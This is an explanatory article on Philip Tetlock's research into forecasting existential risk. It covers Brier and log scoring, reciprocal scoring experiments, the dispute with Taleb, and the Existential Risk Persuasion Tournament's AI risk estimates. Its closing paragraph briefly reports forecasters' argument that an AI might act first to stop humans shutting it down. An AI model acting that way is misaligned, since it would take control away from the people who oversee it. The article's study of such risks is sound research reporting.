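# Philip Tetlock's views on forecasting existential risk and advanced AI

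## What Tetlock says can and cannot be forecast

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent some forty years measuring how well people predict political and economic events. He began in 1984, when American liberals and conservatives were arguing about the Soviet Union's future. Neither side foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, but afterwards, as he recalled in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, almost everyone felt that events had proved them right. So he started asking specialists for numerical forecasts, which they could not reinterpret afterwards. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that when experts said they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% to 70% of the time. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, backed five university teams in a series of forecasting tournaments, in which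 people give probabilities for future events and organisers score them on accuracy (*Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* gives a short history). Tetlock co-led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and described it in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. He later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has applied the method to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

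The IARPA questions resolved quickly and concerned topics such as bond yields and naval skirmishes. Tetlock has been fairly open about how poorly his results apply to extinction, and his views on forecasting it are mostly about where those results stop applying.

### How a tournament scores forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it did not, while one who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Some papers double the score, so that it runs from 0 to 2.

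The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, which is worse. Reporting a number closer to 50% also makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score reflects two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Tetlock illustrates the difference with a city like Seattle, supposing it rains there on 60% of days. A forecaster who says 60% every morning has perfect calibration but no resolution, and earns a Brier score of 0.24. One who says 95% before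 every wet day and 5% before every dry one earns a much better score of 0.0025. In a 2019 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, he said that resolution matters as much as calibration. He found that the more cautious thinkers in his early samples had better resolution as well as better calibration, so hedging alone did not explain their good scores, as critics had suspected.

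A superforecaster is someone who ranked among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. The label refers to their record on the kind of question used in those tournaments.

### Putting probabilities on unique events

William Safire, a *New York Times* columnist whom Tetlock hoped to recruit, thought the tournament idea was dumb, partly because the questions concerned unique events. A unique event belongs to no class of similar cases, so on this view there is no frequency for a probability to match.

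In the 2019 interview, Tetlock takes the objection literally and proposes a test. He would gather the events that smart people call unique into a set labelled "allegedly unique events" and check the forecasts people made about them. If events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time, and those given 70% about seven times in ten, the forecasts are informative even though no single event repeats. He reports that across hundreds of such questions, including Brexit, a Greek exit from the euro and Russian moves in Crimea, the best forecasters were pretty well calibrated, and fairly reliably so over time. He concludes that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Most events resemble some mixture of earlier ones, though the right comparison is harder to find for civil wars than for loan applicants.

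The best forecasters also made fine distinctions between probabilities. Tetlock likes an old joke he heard from the psychologist Amos Tversky, that people can tell apart only "yes", "no" and "maybe". In work Tetlock did with Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser, Barbara Mellers and others, the top forecasters distinguished 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty.

This seems right as a reply to Safire, but it applies to a narrower range of questions than it may appear to. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the organisers chose questions whose probabilities they expected to fall between 10% and 90%, because very easy and very hard questions do little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. On more than 400 of these questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the rival teams and a prediction market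 of analysts with access to classified information. These results are strong evidence about forecasting events in the middle of the probability scale, but the tournaments did not test whether forecasters could distinguish a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 50,000.

### The limits he concedes

In a 2019 interview, Robert Wiblin asked Tetlock which of his findings was most likely to be wrong. Tetlock answered that at a historical discontinuity "I'm not sure there are superforecasters." He added, at his own expense, that this means they disappear just when people need them most. He gave the First World War as an example. In 1910 some people knew that Europe was unstable, but almost nobody expected such a deadly war, and the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and the Second World War all followed from it.

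His second concession was that the tournaments reward forecasters for judging events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, but give them little incentive to distinguish 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion. That difference is enormous when the event is a catastrophe. Untrained intuition doesn't help either. Tetlock cites the finding of Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people either ignore very small probabilities or greatly overweight them, depending on how vivid the danger is at the time.

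Tetlock also expected forecasting skill to fade as the time horizon grows. Wiblin relayed Nick Beckstead's argument that superforecasters do well on almost every topic anyone has tried, from Arctic ice to Colombian drug trafficking, so it is reasonable to expect some skill over decades too, even without data. Tetlock found this interesting but was not persuaded. He compared history to a new deck of cards, which starts in perfect order and loses it completely after about seven proper shuffles. History does not get a full shuffle every year, and it has substantial pockets of stability, but he thought that once enough chance has accumulated, even an ideal forecaster will do barely better than guessing. He expected perhaps some advantage at five to ten years, shrinking steadily, and not a very good job a generation out. He made exceptions for processes that follow known laws, such as the death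 of the sun.

Tetlock said little about forecasting AI in that conversation. When Wiblin suggested that one might project computing power fifty years ahead more safely than the arrival of transformative AI, Tetlock agreed "for some things" and asked whether Moore's Law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, still held. He did name "strong AI dislocating labor markets", along with nuclear war, as an outcome that researchers should link to clusters of shorter-term questions, to see whether the world is heading toward it. He was mildly hopeful about avoiding catastrophe in general. He thought leaders who consulted well-run forecasting tournaments would still have conflicts of interest, but would be less prone to gross miscalculation and more willing to build systems to prevent accidental war.

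Readers of *Expert Political Judgment* sometimes took it to mean they could disregard specialists. In a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading", with the Brexit campaign in mind. He said that there is plenty of pseudo-expertise and that legitimate experts over-claim, but that ignoring them completely is dangerous. He did not favour total deference either. When 80,000 Hours asked him about giving one's own view no more weight than anybody else's, he replied that he had never managed such "monastic discipline". He pictures someone starting from a base rate, such as a 35% chance that a couple will divorce, and adjusting it as news of quarrels comes in.

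### Very small probabilities

Tetlock's oldest suggestion for forecasts of events too unlikely or too distant to check is to test them for coherence. Someone who thinks death in a car accident is more likely than death from all causes together has made an error, and researchers can tell this without knowing either true probability. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) extend the check to time and place. The chance of a war cannot be lower over the next three years than in any one of them, or lower worldwide than in one region. They want forecasters to practise avoiding such errors before they start.

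Requiring forecasts to be coherent rules out some bad ones but still allows a great many. One person can put the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million, and each can be internally consistent.

The other remedy is to change the scoring rule. The Brier formula in the 2022 paper is 2 × (1 − *f*c)², where *f*c is the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be the correct answer. The logarithmic rule is simply ln(*f*c), which has a best value of 0 and no worst value. Take two forecasters, one who gave an event 1 in 1,000 and one who gave it 1 in 100,000:

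| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.996 | −6.9 | 0.000002 | −0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.99996 | −11.5 | 0.0000000002 | −0.00001 |

If the event happens, both forecasters get nearly the worst possible Brier score, and the hundredfold difference between their probabilities changes it by about 0.004. Under the log rule, the forecaster who gave the lower probability scores 4.6 points worse than the other. A forecaster who gave the event zero probability gets a log score of minus infinity, which no other question can offset, whereas a Brier-scored forecaster can make up the loss on other questions.

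This repairs the incentive, but the events may still be too rare to show which forecasters are accurate. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 and a tournament asks 1,000 separate questions of that kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. In that case, a forecaster who said 1 in 100,000 scores better under either rule than one who gave the true risk.

Karger and colleagues oppose punishing low forecasts more heavily than high ones, even though missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm. The log rule punishes a forecast of 0.1% for something that happens exactly as much as a forecast of 99.9% for something that doesn't. It is also proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A skewed rule would reward forecasters for reporting more risk than they believe in. Karger and colleagues think this would confuse and exasperate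 forecasters, and that readers would soon stop trusting the numbers. They would account for the asymmetry later, after forecasters have given their honest estimates and before policy-makers set priorities. If officials consider only risks above 1%, they think researchers should educate the officials rather than change the forecasts. The argument seems sound even for people who favor caution, since an official can add a safety margin to an honest forecast but can't easily subtract an unknown one from a padded forecast.

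### The dispute with Nassim Taleb

Nassim Taleb, the author of *The Black Swan*, thinks this approach is misdirected for extreme risks. He and Tetlock tried to resolve their disagreement in a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it. By 2022, Taleb and his co-authors were calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that tries to assess extreme outcomes through "sports-like tournaments" when more rigorous tools are available, such as extreme value theory (the statistics of rare, very large events).

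His case has force. In many domains a few huge events account for most of the total harm. Better forecasts of next year's temperature are of little use if the forecasters miss a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden jump of three degrees. Checking anyone's calibration on such events could take centuries, and because history can't be rerun, nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. Taleb would rather make institutions robust to large shocks, or even able to gain from them ("anti-fragile"), than try to estimate the chances of those shocks, which he thinks nobody can do.

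Tetlock and colleagues reply that the IARPA work was meant to help analysts with short-range questions, not to assess extreme risks. They accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to lose power as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can adapt to such risks. But they argue that protecting society against every conceivable shock is extremely expensive, so someone has to choose, and choosing requires judging which dangers are more likely. Taleb himself allows that some risk claims are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone could identify those claims without probabilities, and warn that anyone with a frightening enough story could then block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

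Tetlock and his co-authors use signal detection theory to reconcile their position with Taleb's. Forecasting skill determines how many false alarms one must accept to catch a given share of real threats, and where to set the alarm is a value judgment for policy-makers. They illustrate this with curves that are hypothetical, though loosely fitted to tournament results. To catch half of the real threats, superforecasters raise false alarms on 16% of the harmless cases and regular forecasters on 31%. To catch 99%, the figures are 90% and 96%. On these curves, therefore, most of the benefit of skill disappears when one insists on catching almost every threat, as Taleb wants to do.

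Tetlock has the stronger argument about priorities, because deciding how much to spend on robustness against different risks involves judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes the probabilities down. But those judgments may still be poor, and Taleb's doubt about their quality stands until somebody tests it.

### Short forecasts for long-run safety

Karger and colleagues argue that tournaments on existential risk are worth running even if foresight fades within a few years, because survival may be less like one century-long problem than "a succession of much shorter ones", each lasting five to ten years. They rely on modelling by the economists Millner and Heyen, in which policy-makers can often replace long-run forecasts with short-run ones without losing too much, provided they can still adjust their decisions as new information arrives.

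In their simple model, a forecast's usefulness is its accuracy multiplied by what they call rapidity of delivery, which in practice means how much warning it gives. Accuracy is proportional to *d* raised to the square root of the number of years ahead, so it falls as the horizon lengthens. The value of the warning rises steeply with the horizon at first, then hardly at all. Usefulness peaks at 5 to 10 years with fast decay (*d* = 0.75) and at 20 to 40 years with slow decay (*d* = 0.9). The hope for slow decay rests on reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict one another's forecasts and so get immediate feedback.

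The paper presents these curves as hypothetical assumptions, and the results depend heavily on *d*. After 25 years, the fast version retains 24% of the initial accuracy and the slow version 59%. The slow version's usefulness curve is also very flat. With base-10 logarithms, the formulas give a 10-year forecast about 93% of the peak usefulness and a 50-year forecast about 95%. The preference for short horizons is therefore strong only if accuracy decays fast. It also requires dangers to become apparent in time for a response, which may not happen with the discontinuities that worried Tetlock in 2019.

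There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that the most common problem was wording too vague to score. *How feasible is long range forecasting* quotes another problem from the review, that the forecasts rarely included numbers. The best data come from Tetlock's own records. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) revisits questions he asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and which borders would change. The outcomes were known by 2022.

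The specialists did well on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 on the 0-to-1 scale, against 0.057 for the non-specialists. Most of the gap came from resolution. When specialists gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. They also beat a formula that was given the actual frequency of such changes in advance. On borders, expertise made no significant difference (0.097 for specialists, 0.092 for non-specialists), and error grew with the forecast horizon about two and a half times as fast as it did for nuclear weapons. Both groups still beat the same kind of formula.

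So forecasters can show some skill even 25 years ahead, which is more than Tetlock had seemed to expect in 2019. But Tetlock and colleagues say they deliberately favored the forecasters by choosing slow-moving subjects. The samples were also tiny. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone can estimate small probabilities well.

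The 1997 group also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat. Proliferation specialists put it at 11% within 25 years and non-specialists at 18%, though the two groups nearly agreed at 100 years, at 40% and 42%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists' lower forecasts scored better. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists did worse than the non-specialists, by 0.85 to 0.73 on the Brier rule and by a wider margin on the log rule.

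## Scoring forecasts whose answers may never be known

Someone who gives humanity a 2% chance of dying out by 2100 won't find out this decade how accurate that forecast was. Organisers can instead ask about nearer events, such as naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, and score the answers within months, but it is unclear how much they can learn about extinction from those answers. In 2022 Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, described this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, because the questions that organisers can settle soon may not matter and the answers to more important ones may come too late to act on.

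Karger and colleagues propose that forecasters answer clusters of short-term questions linked to a distant outcome, as Tetlock had suggested in 2019. For a scenario in which AI severely disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, experts in 2015 nominated three early signs, looking for ones that would correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with one another. Forecasters would also answer the long-term question itself, and organisers would score those answers with an intersubjective metric, which compares a judgment with other people's judgments instead of with the outcome. Karger and colleagues call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and intersubjective scores the silver standard. They would trust silver scores only where using them reduces noise or bias in the forecasts, or helps to predict things that someone can check.

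### How reciprocal scoring works

Their preferred silver-standard method is reciprocal scoring, which Tetlock had tested a year earlier. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) start by recruiting forecasters with strong records and splitting them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone researches the question, discusses it with teammates and submits a forecast. The organisers then pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast came to the other team's median. Forecasters can therefore be scored within days, even on a question about 2100.

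The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. Players can do well in such a game without caring about the truth. Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise get nothing.

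If all three do the modelling and say 500 million, nobody gains by switching. The same is true if all three say 0 or 100 million, because anyone who does the work and answers 500 million loses the prize. The rules alone give no reason to expect the careful answer.

Two assumptions rule out the outcomes in which players are lazy. The first is that Anna always works hard, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one player does, though not necessarily who. The second is that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. Bob then knows that someone will give the answer careful research produces, so he can match that person only by doing the research himself.

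The second assumption is a strong one for existential risk, since people who have worked on the subject for years still disagree. Even where it holds, careful people may agree on a wrong answer.

The formal model in the 2021 paper has the same gap. Call the true number *θ*. A forecaster who spends effort *e* gets a noisy estimate of *θ* that is right on average and has variance 1/*e*, and then reports a forecast *f*. Her payoff is

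−*α*(*f* − *θ*)² − *π*(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, *α* is how much she cares about being right, *π* is the size of the prize and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort. Her own estimate is her best guess of *θ*. Since other people's estimates also center on *θ*, it is her best guess of *f̄* too, so she reports it honestly. Her expected loss from error is then (*α* + *π*)/*e*, which means that a larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

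All of this depends on the estimates being right on average. Suppose every forecaster relies on the same mistaken theory, so that their estimates center on *θ* + *b*. The average forecast *f̄* also shifts by *b*, so everyone collects the same prize as before.

Karger and colleagues also discuss how players might depart from honest reporting. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased might copy the bias, so they want teams of superforecasters, whose track records suggest they are unlikely to be biased. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language might ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. They answer that if each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An opponent who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median, so the teams must share information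 freely. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on a number in advance. To counter this, they suggest anonymity, monitoring and more than two teams.

In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander was excited by the method but pointed out that it depends heavily on who takes part. If the tournament includes many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict a weak answer, and everyone will converge on it. The forecasters must therefore be good and know that the others are good too.

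### The first test

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave illogical answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. They gave a median and four other percentiles for each quantity.

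The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would win $100 each, and another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. The error scores below use the control group's average as zero, and lower is better. The control group's median is negative because a few very inaccurate forecasters pull its average up.

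| Group | Error of median forecast | Error across all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes (Brier) | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters (reciprocal) | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group, and both clearly beat the control group. On the secondary measure, which covers all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03). Rewarding people for predicting good forecasters' answers seems to make them try, and to make them more accurate than people with no incentive.

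But this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring. Lehmann (2024) observes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters rather than those of a team of their peers. They had reason to think the superforecasters much more accurate than themselves, so honest effort was the obvious strategy. The researchers also rewarded the superforecasters for accuracy against real outcomes, which gave them a reason to forecast accurately. On a question about extinction, neither team's forecasts would be scored against real outcomes.

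### Forecasting what a policy would do

Tetlock and his co-authors wanted reciprocal scoring partly for policy questions, whose answers may never be knowable. The usual approach is to ask for two conditional forecasts, such as deaths if the government mandates masks and deaths if it doesn't. Karger and colleagues explain that the difference between the two forecasts does not measure the effect of masks, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying.

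A hypothetical example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe or mild. Without a mandate, it kills 400,000 people if severe and 100,000 if mild, and a mandate cuts either toll by 10%. Governments impose mandates in 80% of severe pandemics and 20% of mild ones. An honest forecaster then expects 306,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 160,000 if there isn't. The mandate appears to nearly double the death toll, even though it saves lives in both severe and mild pandemics. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) warn in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that conditional prediction markets can mislead in the same way.

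Karger and colleagues respond by having forecasters assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Adoption then gives no information about how bad the pandemic is. In the invented example, the forecaster expects 225,000 deaths with an immediate mandate, against 233,000 in an unconditional forecast. The difference of 8,000 has the right sign, but it is smaller than the 25,000 lives that a mandate saves compared with never having one, because the unconditional forecast already includes the chance that the government will impose one. Karger and colleagues note this in the 2021 paper and suggest a third forecast, for the case in which the government does not adopt the policy immediately.

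Nobody can check the answer with this approach, because the government did not adopt the policy that day. Their second study therefore relied on reciprocal scoring. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies, two of which combined several measures. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year, about 48,000. A $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last, because they expected it to save no lives in 2020.

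Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that either was right. Alexander compared the ranking with Brauner and colleagues' well-known study of what had worked against COVID-19 and found the order roughly similar, though the forecasters rated stay-at-home orders higher. But he said that even a perfect match would not have impressed him much, because the forecasters might have found the study and copied its results. His worry is reasonable because Karger and colleagues had chosen policies that such studies had already examined.

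Only the forecasts of total deaths could be checked against outcomes, and those did poorly. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was about 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the toll had already reached about 317,000 by the end of September. Other forecasters were also too low for 2020, so reciprocal scoring may not have caused the error. Still, the error for 2020 was about twice the largest effect that the teams attributed to any policy, and the teams' agreement with each other did not reveal it.

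After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, which the theory is meant to ensure. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and had deviated by about 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked.

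Neither study tested forecasts more than about a year and a half ahead. The claim that matters most for existential risk, that reciprocal scoring will keep people accurate over decades, remains a hypothesis, as does the idea that two teams will avoid making the same mistake. In 2022 Karger and colleagues acknowledged that convergence "may reflect shared misconceptions" and said the problem is worse for policy questions, where no outcome will ever reveal the error.

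### Later evidence and an alternative

Proxy scoring, a method closely related to reciprocal scoring, rewards people for matching a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the average. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, tested it on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. The 2025 revision of Lehmann's review describes a newer experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring made people significantly more accurate than no scoring did, and about as accurate as the Brier score did. This experiment comes closer to the kind of probability that existential risk involves, but it did not test reciprocal scoring itself.

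Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and found the evidence too sparse and weak to recommend any yet. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, people played repeated rounds of a simple game that rewarded them for matching each other. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers, and told the truth less often than people who received a flat fee. The game was unusually easy to exploit and answering honestly took no effort, so the result may not apply to forecasting that requires a lot of research. But it does show that real players can settle on the kind of outcome that Anna, Bob and Charlie had to avoid. Lehmann also suspects that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than the online participants in the 2021 experiment.

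Karger has since worked with Srinivasan and others on a different design. They note that simply paying people to match a peer brings out only what everyone already knows. In their market, people forecast one at a time and can see all earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns more the further they moved the forecast toward the final one. Since the final forecaster has seen everyone's contribution, that person's forecast can be used in place of the true answer, and people have less reason to hide what they alone know.

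Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, but only if people start from the same prior beliefs and their pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer. A shared misconception breaks the second condition, so this design doesn't solve the problem of shared error either, though it handles private information better.

### Conditional trees

The 2022 proposal includes a way to choose questions, because good scores are of little use if the questions are bad. Teams would compete to build the most informative conditional trees, which are branching sets of questions where near-term events change the probability of a distant outcome. Superforecasters would supply the probabilities.

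Karger and colleagues measure how informative a branching event is with what they call the Evidence Ratio. For an early event *A* and a distant outcome *X*, it is

|mean *p*(*X* | *A*) − mean *p*(*X* | not *A*)| ÷ (*ε* + ½[SD *p*(*X* | *A*) + SD *p*(*X* | not *A*)]).

The numerator is the gap between the average forecast of *X* if *A* happens and the average forecast if it doesn't. The denominator is the average spread (standard deviation) of forecasters' answers within the two branches, plus a small constant *ε* to prevent division by zero. An event scores well if forecasters agree that it would change the outlook for *X* a lot.

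They illustrate this with two trees about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first question in one tree is whether AI scores above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a collection of programming problems. In the other, it is whether the Boston Red Sox win baseball's 2030 World Series. The next question in both is whether annual growth in world GDP exceeds 15% by 2045. In their account, strong AI leads to faster growth and a more threatening world, so the higher risks belong on that branch.

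| First event | Chance of growth above 15% | Catastrophe if growth is above 15% | Catastrophe if it is below | Catastrophe on this branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores above 70% | 45% | 20% | 8% | 13.4% |
| AI scores below 70% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Red Sox win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |
| Red Sox don't win | 15% | 15% | 8% | 9.05% |

The first figure in the last column is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%, and the others are calculated the same way. The first event in the AI tree has even odds, so the tree's overall risk is halfway between 13.4% and 1.4%, or 7.4%. The Red Sox result doesn't change the risk, so the gap and the Evidence Ratio are both zero.

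The gap for the AI tree is 12 percentage points, but the ratio also depends on how much forecasters disagree, which the example doesn't specify. If we assume, for illustration, standard deviations of 6 points on the strong-AI branch and 2 on the other, their average is 4 and the ratio is about 3. With standard deviations of 20 and 4, the average is 12 and the ratio falls to 1.

All the probabilities are illustrative too. The two trees imply different overall risks of the same catastrophe, 7.4% and 9.05%, which is the kind of incoherence Tetlock wants forecasters to learn to avoid.

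The formula has no term for how likely *A* is, so a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo could score very well as an early sign of nuclear extinction, though Karger and colleagues put the chance of such an attack below 1 in 100,000. They therefore advise teams to look for events that are both fairly likely and fairly informative.

Deep disagreement also lowers the ratio, even when everyone would learn something. In an invented example, half the forecasters put the risk at 40% if *A* happens and 20% if it doesn't, while the other half say 2% and 1%. All of them think *A* doubles the risk, but the ratio is only about 0.7 because the two groups' estimates are so far apart. This seems a real drawback for a subject like AI risk. Even a high ratio shows only that forecasters expect *A* to matter, and they can't settle in time whether it does.

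Karger and colleagues expected superforecasters to predict better than specialists, but suspected that specialists would build better trees. They also expected specialists to be slower to notice when events departed from their own trees.

### From forecasts to action

The rest of the 2022 proposal concerns explanations and policies. It includes a persuasion contest in which teams would earn credit for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. If a reader moves from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens, the squared error drops from 0.49 to 0.25, and the team would earn the difference. A team would lose points for persuading readers of something false. The contest became part of a large tournament later that year.

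Teams would then use reciprocal scoring to estimate how much each policy reduces a risk, assuming immediate adoption, and rank the policies by absolute reduction per dollar. At the same cost, halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts for a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. Karger and colleagues think it would be reckless, though, to hold a contest in which experts predict one another's views on which pathogens would be the most destructive after gene editing.

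Karger and colleagues also estimate how much these improvements might reduce existential risk. In their example, engineered diseases have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and a policy chosen on ordinary expert advice lowers that to 8%. They multiply this 2-point reduction by 1.2 for better policy estimates, 1.25 for better explanations, 1.1 for better question trees and 1.3 for better forecasts. The total reduction becomes 4.3 points, which leaves a risk of 5.7%. They call these numbers guesswork, and the 2021 experiments provide little evidence about them, since neither study measured whether better forecasts lead anyone to choose better policies.

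Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity whose members helped fund the work, still thought governments should take an interest. In *How Policymakers Can Build a Better Doomsday Clock*, Ruhl (2022) suggests that such tournaments could provide the probabilities that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' clock does not. He also warns that policymakers struggle to make sense of bare probabilities, and that useful results from the new methods were months or years away.

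## Forecasting the risk from advanced AI

Tetlock has said much more about how to study AI risk than about how large he thinks it is. In a 2019 interview he described himself as "a process guy" who avoids opinions on what his forecasters study. The estimates of AI catastrophe in his papers with FRI colleagues are other people's, mostly the medians of tournament participants. His reticence also has a practical advantage, because participants could easily copy a number that an organiser announced, especially in a contest that pays them for predicting one another's forecasts.

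Tetlock has been more willing to make predictions about forecasters. Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, expected superforecasters to predict better and specialists to build better conditional trees. In the 2022 proposal, they also expected superforecasters to be the "winners" of existential-risk tournaments, and specialists to raise more false alarms by predicting events that fitted their own theories. They thought mixed teams were as likely as not to outperform teams of one kind. They predicted that people who see a threat as imminent would be the most willing to overstate it and to insist that they believed the overstated figure.

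### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021 Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, applied for a grant to run a large tournament on these risks. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his own estimates in *The Precipice*, and some people were claiming to have foreseen COVID-19. In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what large numbers of people thought. Existing estimates also defined AI catastrophe as anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing precise definitions.

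The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team saw another team's arguments. The economist Matt Clancy, who used the results in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

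The organisers scored forecasts up to 2030 against outcomes and used reciprocal scoring for later dates, with the forecasts of both groups as targets. They gave prizes for good written explanations. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
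| Catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Only about 30 AI specialists answered these questions, compared with up to 88 superforecasters. The often-cited figures of 6% and 1% are the two groups' median estimates of extinction from all causes, though people sometimes quote them as estimates of extinction from AI, as Karger does at one point in his interview.

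The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, about twice their figure for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Participants who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone would be logistically very hard, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that past predictions of advanced AI had a poor record. Those who gave high estimates replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might act first to prevent humans from shutting it down.

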